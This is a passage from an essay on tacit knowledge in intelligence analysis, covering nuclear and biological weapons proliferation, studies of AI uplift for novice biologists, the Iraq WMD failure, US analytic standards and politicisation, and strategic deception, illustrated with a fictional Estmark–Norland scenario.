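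Vogel and the historian Michael Dennis have both tried to bring these ideas into intelligence agencies, and they reflect on the experience in *Tacit Knowledge, Secrecy, and Intelligence Assessments* (2018). Scholars like them had an opening because the failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 Iraq war had convinced the American agencies that they needed outside expertise. They consider what helps or hinders collaboration between scholars and agencies, and what kinds of knowledge can come from working with people who must keep secrets.

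According to Vogel and Knight, practitioners at the London workshop said that analysts have little time for long studies because they have to keep producing short reports on current events, which one practitioner called "intelligence journalism". Managers often put biological weapons last when allocating resources. Analysts were under an official directive to consult outside experts, but one analyst described it as "pretty much an unfunded mandate". Some practitioners also complained that since the failures over Iraq, analysts had come to rely on checklists and structured techniques to produce a correct answer, and that deep knowledge and mentoring had suffered as a result.

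They mentioned another difficulty that helps explain why analysts count equipment. There is usually very little evidence that anyone is developing a biological weapon, but an enormous amount of information about biotechnology in general. An analyst with a deadline will naturally use the information she has. H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum that reviews scholarship on international security, summarises Vogel and Knight as suggesting that security analysts lean towards the revolution model and academics towards the evolution model. Each profession may favour the model that fits the evidence it can get, since a sociologist can spend years in a laboratory, while an analyst usually cannot visit the one she is worried about.

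### What the nuclear cases show

Nuclear weapons programmes have a longer record. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis (2013) concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined state. It makes early failures more likely, raises costs and causes delays, so he calls it a "show slower". The inexperienced team in the ten-stage example is slowed in much the same way.

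The Soviet Union had documents from the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy an American design. It still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, but it also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a different design. According to news reports that Dennis cites cautiously, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and nuclear material in 1982, but this help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

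These cases do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with experienced American staff. It is also unknown how long Soviet scientists would have needed without Fuchs's documents, which may have saved them a great deal of time.

A case inside the United States avoids some of these problems. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its designers were well trained and had access to everything the original laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Dennis adds that these designers were trying to do something completely different from Los Alamos, with new materials and techniques. Los Alamos might have failed too if it had tried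 the same thing.

Dennis's discussion of Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War is the most useful to an intelligence analyst. He thinks agencies misunderstood the programme because they did not know how skilled the Iraqis were. They apparently expected Iraq to begin where other states had left off, but Iraq was using a slow method from the Second World War. Analysts who overrate a country's skill in this way may think it is closer to a weapon than it is, or may watch for modern equipment and overlook a programme that uses older methods.

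### Can a state forget how to build a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that, contrary to a common view, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Books and diagrams would survive a long period of disarmament, but skills decay without practice and die with the people who have them. If no new designers learned from the old ones for about two generations, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it.

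Mackenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear laboratories. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say the designers insisted that even the most advanced computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling quickly. Dennis says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

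The designers had an interest in believing that nobody could replace them, and experts may be poor judges of how much of their skill someone else could write down. Some evidence, however, did not depend on their opinion. Dennis notes that between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests were meant to check the simulations, and that designers were often happy if a result came within 25 per cent of their prediction. Explicit calculation was clearly not enough without judgement, but the size of these errors does not show how good that judgement was.

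In the version of their article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate their conclusion. Anyone starting again would know from earlier programmes how hard the task is. They could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work. There might also be simpler ways to make a crude weapon. In the newspaper, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that South Africa took some short cuts.

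If Norland had worked on such a weapon thirty years ago and stopped, Estmark's analyst could learn little from its archive about what Norland could do now. She would need to know whether the people who did the work are alive, and whether anyone learned from them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the same idea to disarmament. He thinks disarmament would be harder to reverse if a state dismantled the whole system behind its weapons, including the skills.

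### Do kits, automation and AI remove the need for skill?

The opposing view is that new technology is "deskilling" biology, so that people with little training can do work that once required experts. A 2009 US government strategy predicted that barriers of expertise and cost would keep falling as biotechnology spread. If this is right, an analyst who assumes that a lack of tacit knowledge will hold a programme back will understate the threat.

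Dennis gives an example of deskilling. When researchers first used a now standard method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and today users need only learn to operate it. What counts as tacit knowledge therefore changes over time, and an assessment of a task's difficulty can go out of date without anyone noticing.

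An intelligence practitioner at the London workshop replied that ready-made technology is hard to repair because its users may not know how it works. This is true, but a buyer whose equipment usually works will seldom need to repair it, and a buyer with a spare kit can use that instead. Kits probably reduce the skill needed for routine steps more than for unusual ones. Someone who can perform each step may still not know how to combine them.

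The small number of biological attacks is weak evidence that lack of skill is the main obstacle. Vogel and Knight relate that one practitioner cited press reports that al-Qaeda spent about $2,000 on biological weapons and nearly $500,000 on the attacks of 11 September. Analysts cannot judge how hard biological weapons are to make from a group that hardly tried. Its leaders may have expected difficulties, feared losing supporters, or preferred methods they knew.

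*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI can give novices the skill they lack. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

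This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. Because only nine people finished, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, a modest sign of benefit. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit.

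*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. Tacit knowledge may explain part of the gap between this result and the laboratory study's, since AI could supply facts but not practical skill. But the two studies also set different tasks, and the laboratory novices were often given bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses the participants' conversations with the AI models and finds that the models frequently gave them wrong advice, which can cause even a skilled person to fail.

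The same analysis found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already be out of date. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the difficulty remains once the advice is right. Professional researchers use AI a great deal but still seem to get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

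The Estmark analyst cannot apply these findings directly to Norland, which can hire trained scientists and have them work together. The trial is more relevant to what an untrained person could do alone. For a state programme, she would want to know whether AI helps a competent team recover from failures faster, which these studies did not test.

### What could the analyst look for?

The analyst can estimate Norland's skill from evidence, just as she would estimate the size of a brigade. She can start with staff continuity. If the same engineers have worked together for eight years, they have probably kept what they learned from earlier attempts, but if half the engineers leave every year, Norland may be repeating its mistakes. She could look at who signs technical papers, who stops publishing, and whether the people who developed a component move with it to the next workshop, as they did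 in the American biological programme.

Training links can show where a new team got its skill. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where aspiring nuclear states find their workforce if they are not hiring unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. Ordinary university courses and civilian industry may train some of that workforce, but they also train people who have nothing to do with weapons, so a long visit by a foreign specialist is more informative. Dennis mentions reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. Such a visit suggests that the hosts lacked a skill and were acquiring it, so the analyst should raise her estimate of what Norland will be able to do next year more than her estimate of what it can do now.

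Failed trials are the hardest evidence to interpret. A failure shows that Norland has not mastered something, but also that its scientists are practising. Vogel complains that people who study technology too often overlook failures. The sequence of failures matters more than any single one. Norland's team is learning if it repeats a trial within weeks and gets further each time, but probably is not if it makes the same attempt every year with the same result. If there are no failures at all, Norland could have not started, be hiding them, or have hired people who have done this before.

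Norland can fake some of this evidence. It could stage a failure to seem harmless or invite a famous scientist to seem dangerous. It would find it harder to fake eight years of staff records, spare-parts purchases and requests for technical help that fit together, so the analyst should look for agreement between sources that no single Norland office controls.

She can then give the minister two estimates instead of one. With the figures from the ten-stage example, she might say that Norland will need about three years with an experienced team and five without one. She might add that she thinks the longer estimate more likely because two of Norland's senior engineers have just retired. If she later learns that Norland has persuaded them to come back, the minister will know which estimate to use.

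## Can a personal judgement be objective, and can others check it?

If the analyst tells the minister that Norland will probably need five years to build its weapon, he may reply that this is only her opinion. She could answer that her estimate will be right or wrong whatever she or anyone else thinks, or that any competent analyst with the same evidence would have reached the same figure. People call an assessment "objective" for either reason, and the first answer can be correct when the second is not.

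### What would make an assessment objective?

American agencies have mostly hoped for the second kind of objectivity. According to Robinson, Marrin argued in 2020 that they inherited this hope from Kent and the other founders. There is a good case for it. If two analysts follow the same method and get the same answer, the minister need not wonder whether one of them was swayed by a dislike of Norland's president. The analyst is safer too, because she can show an angry minister the evidence instead of asking him to trust her. But like two thermometers from the same faulty batch, analysts who share a method can agree and both be wrong.

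James Bruce, a former CIA officer, and Martha Whitesmith, who tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, instead define knowledge as justified true belief, as Herbert does. An agency can then ask separately whether an assessment was true and whether the analyst had good grounds for it. An analyst may have done her job properly if she reasoned well from misleading evidence, but not if she only guessed right.

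An analyst cannot use the truth to decide what to write, because the truth is what she is trying to find out. This is the usual objection to the definition, and it is correct, but the definition is still useful later, when somebody reviews her work. Until then she has only her justification to go on, so Bruce ranks ways of forming beliefs by how reliable they are. Science ranks above authority and habit because scientists have ways to correct their errors.

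The philosopher Edmund Gettier pointed out in 1963 that even a justified belief can be true by luck. Suppose three trusted informants tell the analyst that Norland's army has cancelled leave. They are repeating a story that a clerk invented, but by coincidence the army does cancel leave that same morning. The analyst's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, yet most people would hesitate to say she knew. If her service checked only whether she was right, it would not discover that the story was invented and would go on trusting reports that came from the clerk.

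Critical intelligence studies, which Hamilton Bean, Peter de Werd and Cristina Ivan introduced in a 2021 journal issue, is about power. In Robinson's account, its supporters see intelligence as inherently political and socially constructed, and want analysts to examine their own part in it. Their strongest point is about who chooses the questions. Estmark may have forty people watching Norland's army and nobody asking whether Norland moved the army because Estmark's new radar station frightened it. Even if all forty wrote accurate reports, the minister would still get a distorted view of the crisis.

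Some of these writers go further and, as Robinson puts it, challenge the notion of objective truth itself. This weakens their case, because a critic who says that powerful people misled the public about a war must assume there are facts they misled it about.

Polanyi agrees with the critics that the analyst cannot remove herself from her judgement, and with the positivists that the judgement is about something independent of her. When she says "five years", she makes the claim with universal intent, meaning that she holds it as true for everyone and accepts that she could be wrong. Robinson presents this as a middle way, but he also describes another, "critical realism", whose supporters similarly hold that people see an independent reality through their own perspectives. Polanyi's version entitles the analyst to her first answer, that Norland's progress does not depend on her, but not to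 her second, because another competent person might integrate the same clues differently.

### Is Polanyi a relativist?

Jacobs (2001), in *Michael Polanyi, Tacit Cognitive Relativist*, argues that this middle position fails. Polanyi explicitly denied being a relativist, but Jacobs thinks Polanyi's account of how people hold beliefs commits him to relativism.

The argument starts from a 1952 essay in which Polanyi discussed the Azande of central Africa. They put questions to an oracle by giving poison to a chicken, and took its survival or death as the answer. If two answers contradicted each other, they said someone had gathered the wrong poison or a witch had interfered. These explanations came from the same system of beliefs as the oracle, so each failure seemed to confirm the system. Polanyi thought that Marxists, psychoanalysts and scientists also interpret awkward facts in the language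 of their own beliefs.

In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi applied this to disputes within science. As Jacobs reads him, the two sides in a great controversy have logically disconnected frameworks, think differently and fail to communicate. No evidence or argument independent of both frameworks can establish which is nearer the truth. People can accept a statement as true only within some framework, and Jacobs concludes that this position meets the usual criteria for relativism.

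Polanyi has a good reply about truth, which is that one of us may be right even if I cannot persuade you. In *Science, Faith and Society*, he treats the existence of an impersonal truth that people can discover as part of what scientists believe, and he thinks that sceptics who attack this belief are attacking science. Jacobs's point about evidence is harder to answer. If nobody can give an outsider a reason to prefer the scientist to the keeper of the oracle, the outsider sees two sincere people who each claim to speak for everyone.

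Polanyi's best answer is that real things keep appearing in unexpected ways. The oracle's defenders need a new excuse for each failure, while people who hold a good theory find that it explains things they had not considered. An outsider can often see this difference without joining either side. But this works only if the two sides agree on what happened, which they do more often in some disputes than in others.

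Estmark's two analysts disagree about whether Norland is preparing an attack, but both know what a field hospital is and can agree beforehand that deliveries of fresh blood would favour one view. Jacobs's charge hardly applies to them. It is much more serious for a colleague who believes that Norland always deceives. He takes a quiet border as proof that Norland is hiding something, and if the brigades go home, he calls the withdrawal a trick. He reasons like the Azande, and the service needs others who can point that out.

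### How scientists judge one another

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) explains how scientists' judgements of one another can extend across the whole of science. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, whose members can judge work a little further away. A chemist who cannot assess a paper on bird migration still has some reason to trust it, because a chain of overlapping specialists connects her with people who can.

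Polanyi compares research to assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, few of the pieces in any room will fit together. Giving each helper a full set in a separate room is not much better, since each then works no faster than one person alone. The helpers do best at one table, where everyone can see each new piece go in and look for what fits next to it. He says in *The Republic of Science* that if scientists were completely isolated, they would use up the problems they already had and progress would stop.

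Scientists also have to reject nonsense, partly by using their sense of what is plausible. Polanyi mentions a letter to the journal *Nature* with figures showing that the length of pregnancy in various animals, from rabbits to cows, was a whole number times π. The figures fitted well, but more examples would not have convinced any biologist. Polanyi calls such judgements tacit. He knew that they can also exclude true ideas, and wrote that professional standards must impose discipline and "at the same time encourage rebellion against it".

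This picture is idealised, because scientists depend on grants and senior colleagues, and a whole field can share a mistake. But even sceptical readers can use it as a list of what mutual checking needs, and compare that with conditions in an intelligence service.

| Checking needs | What gets in the way | What can partly restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who can see the evidence | Secrecy and compartments | Giving reviewers access early |
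| Colleagues who know the subject | Few specialists on each problem | Outside experts |
| Freedom to disagree | Hierarchy | Recorded dissent |
| Later results that expose mistakes | Hidden plans, and warnings that change events | Keeping forecasts and scoring them |

### What secrecy and rank take away

An American assessment from December 2016 illustrates the first three rows. The agencies judged that Russia had tried to influence that year's presidential election, and that its president, Vladimir Putin, had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes how they reached the second judgement.

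It rested mainly on one highly classified CIA report. The drafters had seen this report as members of a small secret group, but most of the people meant to check the draft first saw it on 19 December, at the only line-by-line meeting on the text. In Polanyi's terms, a few helpers had worked on the puzzle for months, while the others had one day. They had to read paper copies that staff carried between buildings. The reviewers think this pushed people towards correcting wording and sources instead of reconsidering the argument, and one of the lead drafters was surprised at how little changed.

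More readers might have helped, because a key clause in the secret report was ambiguous. A senior operations officer said that "five people read it five ways". When the CIA reviewers went back to the raw intelligence, they found the drafters' reading fitted it best. The drafters may well have been right, but most of their colleagues had little chance to test their interpretation.

Rank also made checking harder. Just before the meeting, the CIA's director, John Brennan, told his staff that he and the heads of two other organisations strongly agreed about what Russia had intended. The drafters said they felt no pressure to reach a particular conclusion, though some managers who would normally have reviewed the work stayed out of it. FBI leaders insisted on including the Steele dossier, a collection of unconfirmed claims about Trump and Russia. CIA specialists objected that it failed the most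 basic standards, but Brennan overruled them.

Some checking still worked. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, rejected "high confidence" in the "aspired" judgement because there was so little corroboration for it, and settled on "moderate", so readers could see that the agencies disagreed. But nobody wrote out the alternative that worried the dissenters, so readers could not weigh it. The drafters also left out some credible reports that Putin cared less who won.

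Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the review, and it concerns a judgement that Trump resented. Even so, the reviewers called the assessment as a whole defensible and praised much of its sourcing, which they would probably not have done if they had only wanted to please Trump.

Superiors can also interfere after analysts have finished. Just Security describes a 2025 assessment by the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. The council thought it unlikely that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States, although the administration said it was. The intelligence director's chief of staff told the council's leaders to revise the text so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS" (the director or the president). A superior can instruct specialists whom a critic in Polanyi's republic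 would have to persuade.

Peer review helps most when reviewers see the evidence early and do not report to the author's manager. Outside experts have knowledge the service lacks, and although they usually cannot see its secrets, sometimes they do not need to. An army surgeon can tell Estmark's analyst how large a hospital three brigades would need without knowing which brigades she has in mind. Agencies also limit which outsiders they use. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed stopping one central fund from paying for analytic collaboration with non-profit bodies that take money from foreign governments, with some governments exempt. That might keep out foreign influence, but it would also exclude some useful critics.

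### How shared assumptions misled analysts about Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons, prepared in about three weeks. They stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

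The analysts' experience was part of the problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work, and afterwards Iraq lied to United Nations inspectors. They learned that Iraq hid weapons and that they should not be fooled again. The lesson was reasonable, but by 2002 it shaped how they read almost everything.

Some analysts associated a type of tanker truck with the movement of chemical weapons. In 2002 they saw these trucks increasingly often at Iraqi ammunition depots and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons again. The presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that satellites had begun to photograph the depots more often, which could explain much of the increase in sightings. The trucks might have been there in case of fire. These skilled analysts had recognised the trucks correctly but misjudged what their presence meant, as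 the Estmark analyst might with a field hospital.

For biological weapons, the agencies relied chiefly on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about laboratories mounted on lorries. German intelligence would not let the CIA question him before the war. The analysts who used his reports could neither meet him nor learn much about him, so secrecy had removed nearly all the overlapping competence that Polanyi thought mutual checking required.

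In the dispute over the nuclear programme, by contrast, the service did have people competent to judge the question, but their opinion counted for no more than anyone else's. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew much more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and they were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them about the tubes and rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The estimate included these objections, but most agencies sided with the CIA. Competence did not fully protect against error either, since the Energy Department accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

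When analysts failed to find weapons, many took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well, much as the Azande explained their oracle's failures. Hardly anyone seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have destroyed the weapons but still wanted his neighbours, especially Iran, to wonder whether he had them. That would have seemed implausible to people with long experience of Iraq, like the claim that pregnancies last a multiple of π days.

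The analysts knew that they believed Iraq was hiding weapons. What they did not make clear to readers, and may not have noticed, was how many of their separate findings depended on that belief. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that she and her colleagues are reading the evidence correctly. If they are, she thinks it proves that the weapons exist. If they are not, the evidence tells her nothing, and she would put the chance at 20 per cent. Her overall probability should be:

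0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

Reading another fifty reports in the same way would not raise this figure, because it would not make her way of interpreting them more likely to be correct. These numbers are invented, but a reader in 2002 would have understood the situation better from "about 84 per cent, if we are right about how Iraq behaves" than from a statement that Iraq had the weapons.

A better method might not have produced the right answer. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, thought that good analysts would have been less certain but would probably still have believed that Iraq had active programmes. Less certainty would have been an improvement, because a minister who hears "probably" has a reason to wait for the inspectors.

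### What American analysts now have to state

According to The Cipher Brief, the agencies adopted common standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the failure over Iraq. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI dates the first version to 2007 and the revisions to January 2015 and June 2023, and it still listed the directive in July 2026.

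ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards, several of which address mistakes like those made over Iraq. Analysts should describe how good their sources are, including any possible deception. They should distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, they should state it openly and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives and name signs that would change their minds.

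They also have to express likelihood in fixed terms. A "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, "unlikely" 20 to 45, and "very likely" 80 to 95. Analysts must put any confidence level, which concerns the basis for their judgement, in a separate sentence from the likelihood of the event, so that readers do not confuse the two.

If Estmark had the same rules, its analyst could write that there was a roughly even chance of an attack, since she had calculated 47 per cent. She would have to state her assumption that the three informants had not heard the story from the same person. If they had, the probability would be 33 per cent, and she would write "unlikely" instead. She would also describe the bluff and the exercise as alternatives, and name deliveries of fresh blood as a sign to watch for. The minister could then see that his decision depended partly on whether the informants had all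 been talking to the barracks clerk.

But she can state only the assumptions she has noticed. A group that has believed the same thing for ten years could follow every rule and still not state that belief, because none of them thinks of it as an assumption. The Cipher Brief warns that the standards can become a performance, and this is one way that could happen. A newcomer, or someone from another desk, may be better placed to ask why everyone is so sure that Norland's president gives the orders.

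### Who decides whether they have met the standards?

The wording of the standards has changed little recently, but people have argued fiercely about who should apply them. In February the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the past decade. A board that advises the president had chosen the reports, and internal reviewers led by the CIA's deputy director agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. The agency released parts of three reports, which covered women in white extremist movements, pressure on gay activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

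Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, read the three and disagreed. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he says that they made clear judgements, cited reporting and did not recommend policy. He argues that a sensitive subject is not evidence of bias, and that public retractions will teach analysts which conclusions get them into trouble. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), Senator Mark Warner says that intelligence professionals should make such decisions.

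An outside board can in principle find faults that colleagues have missed, and the case of Iraq shows that professionals can share a blind spot. But Polanyi's account gives a reason to agree with O'Neill that other specialists should be able to read the board's criticism, answer it and see whether it persuades people who know the subject. Because 16 of the 19 reports are still secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the board was right about them.

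Analysts must also be able to disagree without losing their jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that about 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council or been removed, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts are learning to stay silent because of dismissals and lost security clearances. The Senate committee's 2025 bill would require every agency to survey its staff each year about objectivity and train them to avoid political bias. The survey could detect fear if staff trusted it enough to answer honestly. Under the directive, analysts can already take complaints in confidence to an independent official, the Analytic Ombuds.

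### Can a track record replace stated reasons?

Suppose the Estmark analyst has listed all her evidence and still feels that this autumn is different in some way she cannot describe. Polanyi would not be surprised. If the standards required a complete statement of grounds, neither she nor a chemist could ever meet them.

ODNI allows an analyst's confidence to rest partly on her "understanding of the topic", which leaves some room for experience she cannot put into words. But it also says that relevant information and coherent reasoning should support every judgement. Under these rules, a feeling she cannot explain could make her somewhat more confident in a conclusion she had argued for, but it could not be her only ground for a conclusion.

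That seems about right for a first draft. She can then follow Heuer's advice and look for what she has left out. If she finds that the tents stand closer to the road than last year, she has a reason to give. If she finds nothing, the minister may still want to know that she is uneasy, as long as she tells him it is only a feeling.

He might then use her record to decide how much weight to give her judgement. Some philosophers, notably Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even when the believer cannot explain it. People likewise trust a thermometer because it is reliable, whether or not they know how it works. The standards help here too, because others can later score a judgement expressed as a probability, as Mandel and Barnes did in Canada.

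A record is easy to misread, though. An analyst whose hunches were right eight times out of ten may just have been lucky. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time, so if a service has twenty analysts who are all guessing, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of them will have such a record. A manager who searches the files for the analyst with the best intuition will probably find someone who seems to have it, even if nobody does. He should then test her on the next twenty cases.

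The cases also have to be of the right kind. An analyst who has correctly identified nine autumn exercises has shown that she can recognise an exercise. She may never have seen Norland prepare for war, so her record is little evidence of whether she would recognise those preparations.

Even an excellent record only gives the minister grounds to trust the analyst. It does not help a colleague find her mistake in a particular case. If she writes down, as one of her reasons, that the Fourth Brigade has arrived, a colleague can tell her that it was the Fifth. So the minister should want the reasons the analyst can give as well as her record, and rely on the record mainly for what she cannot put into words.

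### When an opponent plants the clues

A deceiver would also like an analyst to have a good record. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly moved troops towards the Suez Canal and held exercises there. Israel partly mobilised in May, at considerable cost, and no attack came. Analysts who said that nothing would happen were right again and again, until Egypt attacked in October under cover of another exercise. Egypt had planted misleading clues and had also given Israel's experts the misleading experience from which they learned what such clues usually meant.

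An opponent who can see how analysts react has a further advantage. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to invent an army group in south-east England, so that Germany would expect the invasion at Calais. The Allies were reading some of Germany's secret messages, so they could find out which stories German officers believed and build on those. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include quick, clear feedback, which only the Allies were getting in this case.

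Tacit integration can make matters worse, because people find a pattern convincing when its parts support one another, and a competent deceiver makes sure that they do. If Norland puts up an empty hospital, cancels leave and lets the driver hear about it, the analyst may feel that the evidence fits together exactly as it would before a real attack. She might suspect a case that fits too well, since real events usually include some details that don't fit, but this check is unreliable because a clever opponent will add a few.

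The analysts in 2002 made the opposite mistake of suspecting deception too readily. Calculating a likelihood ratio helps guard against this. Suppose Estmark's analyst sees no ammunition trucks. She thinks there would be a 60 per cent chance of seeing none if Norland were preparing an attack and trying to hide them, and a 90 per cent chance if it were on exercise. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds, so she should reduce the odds of an attack by a third. Even if Norland could hide its trucks perfectly, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so seeing no trucks is at best very weak evidence of an attack.

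Deception also makes it risky to write reasons down. Once the analyst has written that she looks for blood deliveries, her colleagues can check her reasoning, but if the document leaks, Norland will know what to fake. A clue she cannot name is harder to steal, which is an advantage of tacit judgement, though a limited one, because Norland could still discover what alarms her by putting up hospitals and watching what Estmark does. Estmark could keep her list of signs to a small group, provided it included someone who knows Norland well and does not work for her section chief. That person could ask how much each sign would cost Norland to fake, and whether Norland could know that Estmark is looking for it.
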